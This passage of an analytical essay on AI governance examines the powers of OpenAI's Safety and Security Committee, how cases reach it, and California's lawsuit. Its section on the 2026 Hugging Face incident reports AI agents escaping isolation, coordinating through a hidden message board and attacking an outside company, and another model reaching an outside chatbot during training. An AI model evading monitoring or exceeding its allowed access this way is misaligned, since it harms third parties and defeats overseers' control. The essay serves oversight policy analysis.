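*For a year Larkspur's board has reviewed every product launch and has never asked about a training run. A new contract gives it an approval right "consistent with current practice". In March it objects to a training run. The company's lawyers point out that it has never approved one before.*

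News reports tend to describe the power more simply. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, says the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models. That may well be correct, but it goes further than OpenAI's 2024 announcement, which said the committee shared this authority with the full board. Only the contract could show which version is right.

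OpenAI's more recent wording does little to clarify whether a decision needs the committee's consent. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says that the Safety Advisory Group, the panel of company staff, "may" review safety determinations and that the committee "may" provide oversight. If consent were required, one would expect "must".

### The power to order safeguards and halt releases

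Paragraph 11 is the strongest of the four. It lets the committee "require" steps that reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". "Require" means the committee can give orders, whereas Kolter spoke of requests. The committee can also order less than a halt, such as more tests or a better safeguard.

The committee may do this even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI's managers therefore can't settle a dispute with the committee by showing that a model scored below the limit in the company's safety framework. The paragraph lets the committee be stricter than the thresholds, but it doesn't address whether the committee could approve a model that the thresholds would block.

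It is unclear whether the committee can stop a training run. The company would argue that it cannot, because the text allows measures "up to and including" halting a release, and stopping a training run is a stronger measure than that. The committee would reply that paragraph 9 covers development, and that oversight of development is worth little if every order has to wait for a release. It might add that pausing a training run for a week is a milder step than cancelling a launch. The committee's argument seems stronger, but if a training run is going wrong, the committee may not win the dispute in time to stop it.

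Neither paragraph sets a time limit on a halt. Under the 2024 announcement, delays would last until the safety concerns were addressed, but it did not specify who would decide when they had been. If the committee has an approval right, it can presumably withhold approval until it is satisfied.

Delaware's commitments are similar. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary includes the power to halt releases below the risk thresholds and describes the committee as a "critical decision maker". The summary does not mention the contract, but Not For Private Gain compared the formal documents from both states and found the contractual approval right in each.

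### What the committee can find out

Paragraph 10 gives Kolter, as chair of the Safety and Security Committee, the right to observe the PBC's board and its committees. The right does not extend to the Safety and Security Committee's other three members, but this made little difference in October 2025 because they sat on the PBC's board.

Paragraph 13 of the agreement with the California Attorney General may turn out to be more useful than those four paragraphs. It requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including access to advanced research, AI models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This provision is unusually clear about who settles a dispute, and it favours the overseer. The committee could use it, through the Foundation's board, to get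 its own engineers, though there is no public sign that it has tried.

### Who settles disagreements

No public document says who decides what "safety and security" covers. If the committee thinks it has a right to approve something and the PBC disagrees, the unpublished contract may or may not name someone to settle the dispute. The parties to that contract are two organisations with nearly the same directors, so neither is likely to take the other to court.

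The attorney general is a more credible enforcer. Disputes under the California agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit Foundation, and the PBC did not sign as a party in its own right. If the PBC ignored the committee, the attorney general would therefore probably have to argue that the Foundation had breached the agreement. A judge might then have to define the phrases that OpenAI and the state left open.

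That had not happened by late 2026, although on 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the PBC in the right court over the Hugging Face incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight". But the laws cited in its caption concern unfair competition and public nuisance, and a court could decide a case on those grounds without ruling on what the committee was entitled to approve. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

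### Two formal requests

For more than a year after the committee became an oversight body, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it had used its powers. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter was more forthcoming in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and the wait had delayed the model. He added that nobody had pushed back.

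This is good evidence that the committee reviews at least some models before release and can delay a launch just by asking questions, which gives it influence regardless of what the contract provides. But it is the only evidence of its kind, and it came from the committee's chair in a case where OpenAI was a defendant. He did not publicly name the two models or explain what was wrong with them, and the length of the delays is not known. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee or that it never asked for anything expensive.

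In every known intervention, the committee delayed a model. Nothing public shows it stopping a training run, an evaluation or an internal deployment. If the same was true before October 2025, the phrase "consistent with current practice" looks like a real restriction on its powers.

It is unknown whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation into the incident. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents by early September, according to Cadena 3.

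### Part-time members and borrowed staff

The committee's members are directors with other jobs, and they have to judge very complex software that OpenAI is developing quickly. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a prominent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

Ten months later Calvin was one of the five signatories of a report by Not For Private Gain, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it announced were for grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".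 That is an odd description of the organisation that houses the Safety and Security Committee, but it shouldn't be given too much weight, because he was asked about staff for safety research, which the nonprofit was never meant to do.

OpenAI's answer, as far as it has given one, is that the committee can rely on the company's own leaders and staff. Its 2024 announcement promised briefings by company leaders and regular contact with the safety and security teams. This is sensible in one respect, because the people who ran the tests understand them best, and a small independent staff would spend much of its time asking them to explain. But they work for managers whose decisions the committee is supposed to check, and those managers can reassign them. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 web page critical of OpenAI, reports that the company dissolved four safety teams over about two years.

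The same page overstates the agreement by claiming that it requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, and does not mention the committee. If the Foundation never asks for staff, the PBC does not breach the paragraph by providing none.

### Two boards, mostly the same people

When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The other directors owed duties to both organizations, so the same people would propose a release as directors of the business and supervise it as directors of the charity. The agreement requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in how to keep the two roles separate, given by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

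The overlap grew in July 2026, when David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are large enough customers to appear on OpenAI's website.

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent one of the main techniques for training language models on human feedback. He is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, not a member, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He still advises the US government on AI, but in that role he takes no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in evaluations of models.

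In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that the committee's other members were taking the problem seriously, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

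Christiano's appointment probably also met a deadline. Paragraph 14 of the agreement with the California Attorney General required that, within a year, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director at the time of signing, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board. Delaware's version requires two directors who are not on the PBC's board, and he clearly counts as one. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the requirement but complains that two out of eleven is still very few.

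The proportion is better on the committee itself. If the original members all remain, two of its five members now sit only on the nonprofit's board. The three who sit on both boards could still outvote them if the committee decides by majority.

### What OpenAI has not published

By September 2026, OpenAI had not published the board resolution or the contract that creates the approval right, and neither appeared to be public by December. The agreement entitled the attorney general to a copy of the contract, so the state is better informed than the public.

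| Document | What it would show about the committee | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| California agreement, October 2025 | Its powers in outline | Yes |
| PBC's certificate of incorporation | The mission-only duty | Yes |
| Board resolution of 15 September 2024 | The full list of its powers | Not by September 2026; no sign of it by December |
| Contract between the Foundation and the PBC | What it must approve, and how | Not by September 2026; no sign of it by December |
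| Support and services agreement | The staff and access available to the Foundation | Not by September 2026 |
| First annual report on the mission | Possibly how it has used its powers | Not by September 2026; no sign of it by December |

The good reasons for keeping the committee's discussions secret don't apply to the text of its powers. The discussions probably cover weaknesses in unreleased models, and managers may be franker in private. But publishing a short contract clause that defines "PBC actions relating to safety and security" would not help anyone attack a model.

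The agreement requires the PBC to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain expected the first report soon after the restructuring's anniversary in late October 2026. It called for the report to define "safety and security", list the occasions when the committee delayed a release or required safeguards, and give figures for the committee's staff and funding. OpenAI does not have to include any of this, because the agreement requires only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission.

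The attorney general can ask for more in private. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The agreement does not provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee.

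## Which decisions reach a safety board

A safety board with the power to halt a release can use that power only if it learns of the release in time. Triggers and referrals determine what the board learns about, and managers normally control both. They judge whether a model counts as new and whether a test score is high enough to matter. A board with all its written powers intact can therefore still see only what managers think it should see.

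### The Deployment Safety Board

By 2022 OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor, which was building OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine. The board was meant to review important new models for serious risks before either company released them. At least one public test of GPT-4 took place without the board's review, and OpenAI's leaders later disagreed about whether the board had to review GPT-4 Turbo.

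The test took place in India in 2022. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Kevin Roose, New York Times, 2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tried out GPT-4 on Bing users there without the board's approval. Kokotajlo had heard this from other people. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had involved any OpenAI model. It later corrected this, saying that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. The correction is better evidence than Kokotajlo's claim, because Microsoft had no reason to admit to unreviewed tests that hadn't happened.

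OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the missing approval by accident. According to Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), in the Wall Street Journal, an employee brought it up with one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features, but director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

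Bing's users in India were members of the public, and the point of reviewing a model first is to find its faults before the public does. This applies even to a small test in one country, though an engineer could understandably regard such a test as less than a release.

GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, came out in November 2023. In Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need the joint board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. His denial doesn't settle whether the model needed approval. The name "Turbo" suggests an improved version of a model the board already knew. Larkspur's managers, in the invented example, used the same argument when they called their next model an update.

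Neither case required a change to the board's powers. Microsoft went ahead in India without a referral to the board. With GPT-4 Turbo, the people arguing over whether the launch required board review were the ones who wanted to launch. Toner's request for paperwork was useful because a director who can compare a list of launches with a list of approvals can find unapproved launches without waiting for a referral.

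### Referrals under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's current rules are much clearer about who decides whether a model needs review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or changed deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability for which the company has not already documented its safeguards. The examples include:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
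- AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's own staff use them
- big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights
- minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

The framework would probably cover a small test on the public in India today, and it would cover GPT-4 Turbo if that was a frontier model or turned out much more capable than expected. When it's unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company staff, decides.

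Staff run automated tests on each covered model and report the results to the advisory group. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks human experts to examine it more closely. It also assesses the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision.

The same chief executive's office appoints the group's members and its chair, for one year at a time. It can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The framework does not limit this exception to emergencies, where there is a reasonable case for it because an advisory group could otherwise block an urgent decision by not meeting.

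The Safety and Security Committee comes last. It gets "visibility into processes", may review decisions, and may demand reports and information, and the board can reverse managers' decisions. The committee can therefore act on its own initiative, which is a strength. But the framework lists no decision that managers must send to the committee, so it can use its power over a particular case only if it knows the case exists.

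### Two frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for Californian and European regulators, differs from the Preparedness Framework in several ways.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Covers agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight |
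| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with outsiders if it thinks a deployment warrants it and good testing is available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Duty to stop development | Halt at the "Critical" level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None; OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high |
| Harm it aims to prevent | Death or grave injury of thousands, or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
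| Safety and Security Committee | May review decisions and demand reports | Receives material changes to the framework itself |

Not For Private Gain describes the newer document as a watered-down version of the older one. This is accurate for internal deployment and stopping development, but less convincing for outside testing. The coalition contrasts the older document's commitment to work with third parties with the word "may" in the newer one. But the older commitment applies only if OpenAI "deems" that a deployment warrants it, and for tests of capabilities only "when available and feasible". OpenAI could therefore meet the commitment without any outside testing if it never deemed such testing warranted.

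The newer framework covers more harms than the older one. It counts an incident with 51 deaths, while the older framework's threshold is in the thousands. It also covers models that manipulate people on a large scale, a subject OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. But its rules apply at fewer stages and require less, so a safety board would have fewer occasions to act.

The older framework has never been a very firm promise either. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the April 2025 text, said the new version dealt much better with misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) inside the company than the previous version, which had a single sentence on alignment. But it objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works, "so the PF isn't much of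 a commitment". It also noted that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment.

### The duty to stop, tried on Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, while one at "Critical" needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

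OpenAI had to apply this rule in August 2026. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and the evidence on Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Work on Astra that met the new security requirements continued, while much of the rest waited. The large run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI formally placed Astra at Critical on 1 September.

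OpenAI may well have complied with the wording of its halting rule, but it did not update the framework before a model reached Critical, as the framework had anticipated. Not For Private Gain complains that the company improvised its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could answer that it had specified the safeguards by the time it restarted the run, and that the rule does not require them to be in any particular document. It also paused the run, at considerable cost, when it could have argued about definitions. But the company wanted to resume and also decided when it had specified enough, and the framework does not require anyone outside management to agree. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August and does not appear to have published one by December.

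### Why a law can reward the narrower document

OpenAI says it has two frameworks because they do different jobs. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds practical reasons. The Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it may define catastrophe differently, and it does not depend on the legal computing-power thresholds that decide which models a statute covers.

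These reasons are sensible. A regulator in Brussels and a researcher in San Francisco don't need the same document, and requiring lawyers to approve every experimental idea in a company's safety policy would reduce the number of such ideas.

The arrangement also has a legal effect that OpenAI's explanation leaves out. SB 53, California's AI safety law, lets the state seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer breaks its own published framework. Each additional promise in the framework therefore increases the company's legal exposure, while omitting a promise that the statute doesn't require carries no penalty. If a company can put its ambitious promises in a separate document that is not its framework under the statute, it can keep advertising them and face penalties only for breaking the modest ones.

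*Larkspur's safety framework has a rule that training stops whenever a model disables its monitoring. Its lawyers work out that an engineer who misses one such event could cost the company a million dollars. They do not advise the managers to abandon the rule. They suggest moving it to a document called "Our Approach".*

OpenAI probably worries more about being found in breach of a safety law than about a million-dollar penalty, which is small for a company its size. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's law, which OpenAI disputed. Not For Private Gain treats the same release as a possible breach of the Preparedness Framework. Three months after the watchdog's claim, OpenAI published the narrower framework as the one that counts under the statute. The timing is consistent with an effort to avoid being found in breach, but it doesn't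 show that this was OpenAI's motive, since the company also had European rules to satisfy.

The incentive matters for safety boards because the framework often determines what triggers a board's review. If the duty to halt development is in a document that the state cannot enforce under SB 53, the company's own directors are best placed to enforce it. OpenAI's committee may be stricter than either framework, but it first has to know that a threshold is in question.

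### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 700 AI agents. It is the best available test of which decisions reach OpenAI's committee, because we know roughly what staff decided in the weeks beforehand and on which days.

Not For Private Gain recounts that in May a team at OpenAI noticed agents that were meant to be isolated from each other leaving messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the message board to help them move through OpenAI's network, and the people on call decided that the evaluation did not have to stop (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

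On 4 July a service that the agents had been exploiting failed. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents found another way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI decided | Public evidence that the committee knew at the time |
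|---|---|---|
| 27 June | On-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert | None |
| 4 July | Staff took the failed service offline, revoked credentials and reported the flaw | None |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the evaluations | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face | Yes; OpenAI put its review of the incident under the committee's oversight |

Despite the "None", someone may have told the committee, perhaps by phoning its chair, Zico Kolter, on 28 June, without OpenAI disclosing it. The only firm evidence is a spokesperson's statement from after the attack about the committee's role in the review, quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

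None of the four decisions was a public release, so a trigger tied to releases would have missed them all. European law has a similar gap, because its duty to report serious incidents begins when a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the main model in the attack was a research model that was never on the market.

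### Would OpenAI's rules have required a referral?

The 27 June test alert probably would not reach a safety board under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework lets OpenAI choose a version of a model for review partway through development if its forecasts justify that, but the listed examples do not include an alert during a test. There is also a fast track to the advisory group for severe risks that develop quickly. Staff "can" request it, so someone has to recognise the emergency first.

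The *Frontier Governance Framework* fits the facts somewhat better because it covers some internal risks from models that get around oversight, and agents with a secret message board are a fairly good example. In the framework, OpenAI refers to an internal plan for safety incidents, under which staff assess an incident's severity and notify the "appropriate internal teams". The public description of that plan does not mention the committee. The plan itself may mention it, but OpenAI has not included the plan in the framework.

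The on-call staff deserve some sympathy, because security tools raise a great many alerts and most are harmless. Part-time directors could not sensibly judge each one, and they would soon stop reading if they received them all. According to California's later complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Reviewing those cases alone would have been a lot of work for a committee.

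The decision of 7 July was a much better candidate for referral. The immediate emergency was over, and OpenAI had three days to consider a fairly simple question, whether it understood what the agents had done well enough to restart the tests. A rule could bar evaluations from restarting after an escape until the committee, or at least its chair, has seen an explanation. Because it would apply when work resumes rather than at release, it would have covered this decision, and it would not have sent the directors every alert. The committee might still have accepted the same explanation that satisfied the staff.

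OpenAI also lacked information. The company usually has a separate AI model read the step-by-step reasoning its models write out to catch bad behaviour, but these monitors, which might have prompted a referral, were not running on the evaluations in question. The Preparedness Framework, which sets the committee's context, had warned fifteen months earlier, in April 2025, that a model able to get past sandboxing and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

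No one could have referred the attack to a safety board while it was happening, because OpenAI didn't know about it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without knowing that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI worked this out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had.

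Outsiders have not independently examined all four decisions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents cooperated. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's 37-page report for the decisions of 27 June and 4 July. OpenAI deserves credit for including these decisions, since both are embarrassing.

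### What OpenAI changed afterwards

By November 2026 OpenAI had set much earlier triggers for safety review. It now divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A model therefore needs a review before staff start using it for their daily work, even if no customer ever sees it. This closes the gap that let Larkspur's unreleased model go without review for eight months.

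There is also a control on individual jobs. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that gives every research task its own identifier and can cut off a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough. If the system fails, all model requests stop until it is working again. Covered jobs now cannot run without prior approval, whereas on 27 June the evaluation continued by default unless somebody stopped it.

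These are substantial improvements, and they would have required someone to make a decision before the July evaluations began, but they don't specify who. OpenAI's public description doesn't require that a failed safety case, or a decision to restart after an escape, go to the Safety and Security Committee. As before, the committee "may" oversee such determinations.

In September the new monitoring detected a model that had used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot during training. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, for the second time in three months, and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

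### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters.

California's 31-page complaint against OpenAI makes two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the state's argument that the possible damage to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any value unsafe testing has for society.

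AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an allegation of "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant supervision. "Oversight" here seems to mean people and software watching the tests. An allegation that managers failed to tell the committee would be a different complaint, though the decision of 27 June could support either.

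Neither claim is a direct action under SB 53 for breaking a safety framework. But a law against misleading the public can apply to a safety promise wherever the company made it, so the state could still sue Larkspur over a promise it moved into "Our Approach". The state would have to show that the statement was misleading, which is harder than showing that the company broke a rule. Even so, the company would benefit less from moving the promise, which may weaken the incentive to publish a narrow framework.

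The money at stake may be modest. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and penalised both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by misleading statements. Bonta also wants OpenAI to hand over profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that he is also asking for a court order that would make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its test environments. This is probably the most important remedy, because a judge could then enforce controls that OpenAI has so far adopted voluntarily.

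Bonta's "80 known incidents" are cases OpenAI reported to his office in which the company lost control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed attacks on other companies. His office also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, so the full number is unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times.

OpenAI denies that it has something to hide. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with the problem. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI. That objection has some basis, since agents from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems in 2026, although Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's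 case was the most serious. No court had ruled on any of the allegations by late November.

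## Who can change a safety board's powers

Most changes to a safety board's powers start inside the company, although California's lawsuit could end with a judge imposing controls on OpenAI. Some internal changes need only a manager's signature, while others need the consent of directors, shareholders or a state official. How easily outsiders could find out about a change matters almost as much as who must approve it, because they can't object to a change they don't know about.

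### Five sources of a board's powers

Powers that come from company policy are the easiest to change, since the managers who wrote the policy can usually rewrite it. Changing a board resolution takes a majority of the directors, but a resolution is an internal document that the company can keep private. Changing a contract takes the agreement of both parties, which is weaker protection when the same people control both. OpenAI's two boards overlap, so mostly the same people would be deciding for both sides on any change to the committee's approval right.

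A corporate charter, which OpenAI and Anthropic call a certificate of incorporation, is harder to change. In Delaware, the directors normally propose an amendment, the shareholders vote on it, and the company files it with the state, where anyone can order a copy. Anthropic amended its certificate in the autumn of 2026. Within weeks, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explained the result on the internet forum LessWrong.

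An agreement with a public authority brings in somebody who doesn't work for the company at all.

| Source of the power | Who must consent to a change | Who must hear about it | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Managers, sometimes directors | Nobody, unless a law or contract says so | Only if the company publishes it or a law makes it do so |
| Board resolution | A majority of directors | Nobody outside the company, by default | Probably not |
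| Contract | Both parties | Anyone named in the contract or a related agreement | Probably not |
| Corporate charter | Directors and normally shareholders, sometimes also the holder of a special share | The state where the company is registered | Yes, if somebody looks |
| Agreement with a public authority | The company and the authority | The same two | Only if one of them publishes it |

OpenAI's committee depends on a board resolution, a contract, the charter, the agreement with California and company policy. Company policy matters because it includes the safety framework, which helps determine which models get a review. Managers could therefore reduce the committee's workload by changing the framework, without changing the other four.

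### What OpenAI must tell California

The agreement with the California Attorney General has separate notice rules for the committee's contract, the committee's authority and a short list of corporate changes.

Under paragraph 9, OpenAI must "promptly" give the attorney general any material amendment to the contract that contains the approval right. "Promptly" suggests that the attorney general sees it after the parties have signed. Paragraph 11 is better because the nonprofit must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. But it sets no minimum period, so notice given the evening before might be enough.

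Paragraph 19 is much stricter. The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these:

- a change of control of the PBC, OpenAI's business arm
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, or materially reduces the rights of its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

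California would get three weeks' notice if OpenAI moved its headquarters to Texas, but cutting the committee's powers is not on the list of changes that require this notice. If the committee lost some of its authority over new models, the state might get only one day's notice.

The supporting rules in paragraph 20 also apply only to the 21-day notices, not to notices about the committee. A 21-day notice must include all the material facts and does not count as filed if any are missing. The attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction at the nonprofit's expense.

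Advance notice gives the attorney general time to telephone the directors, ask questions or go to court, but it does not let him block a change by refusing consent. A charity still has good reasons to keep him happy, since he supervises it. Notice is much less useful if it arrives after the change has taken effect.

But OpenAI promised more than notice. Under paragraph 11, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safeguards, up to halting a release. If the nonprofit abolished that authority, it would seem to break the agreement even with notice. OpenAI could argue that the same paragraph provides for material changes and so must permit them. The better reading is probably that OpenAI may add to or rearrange the committee's powers, but may not remove the one that the paragraph guarantees.

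Paragraph 9 offers similar protection by referring to the authorities in a resolution dated 15 September 2024. A weaker resolution passed later would not change what OpenAI promised California. OpenAI also cannot end the agreement alone, since that requires the written consent of both parties.

The public would probably learn of a cut to the committee's powers late or not at all, because the agreement does not require anyone to publish the notices. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no sign of any event that required 21 days' notice and reported that the PBC had not amended its charter. The coalition could be sure about the charter because charters are public, but it could not tell whether the committee's unpublished contract was still in force.

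### Small changes

The agreement does not define "material". Lawyers usually call a fact material if a reasonable person would want to know it before making the decision. Taking away the committee's power to delay releases would qualify, while moving its briefings from monthly to quarterly might not. The nonprofit makes the first judgement because it has to send the notice. If it decides a change is not material and sends no notice, the attorney general may not know there is a judgement to dispute.

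*Larkspur must tell the state about any material change to its board's authority. In January it shortens the time the board has for a review. In April it lets managers approve minor updates, and in July it does the same for models below a certain size. In October it exempts models for business customers. Each change removes about a tenth of the cases that the board would still have caught. By December the board catches a third fewer cases than it did a year earlier, and the lawyers have never seen a change big enough to report.*

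One fix is to make the company report every change and let the state decide which ones matter. This would produce a lot of paperwork, but a safety committee's powers fit on a few pages and should rarely change. Another is to compare the committee's powers each year with those it held on a fixed date, so that four small cuts count as one large one.

Neither fix would help if OpenAI left the committee's "authority" unchanged but narrowed its definition of a frontier model. The committee would keep every power it had, but staff would assess fewer models. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons. But for OpenAI, that duty covers only the narrower of its two frameworks.

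### What a share offering could change

OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. A public offering does not itself require 21 days' notice, but companies often rearrange their share classes beforehand, which could require it.

Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors, to rewrite the article that states the mission, or to amend the charter in ways that specifically harm the nonprofit's special shares. The nonprofit has this veto only while it holds those shares, and its board may decide to give them up. That would presumably be a change of control, so California would at least get three weeks' notice.

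Paragraph 7 does not list the directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety questions. If the duty is also outside the article on the mission, the nonprofit would have to argue that removing it hurts the special shares in particular. The nonprofit appoints all the directors and can remove them, so they are unlikely to delete the duty against its wishes. The more likely danger is that both boards want the same amendment.

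Gioino (2026) interviewed Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Fried said that if OpenAI's structure makes its shares hard to sell at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company go back to the attorneys general and ask for changes to the 2025 agreement. California could agree to this on its own, but Delaware would have to decide separately about its own commitments.

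A public offering could also help the committee's supporters. US securities rules require a company to describe its governance to investors and file its material contracts. OpenAI's lawyers might conclude that the committee's approval right is material, since it can hold up the company's main product. OpenAI would then have to file the contract, making public a document that safety advocates had failed to get published.

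### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

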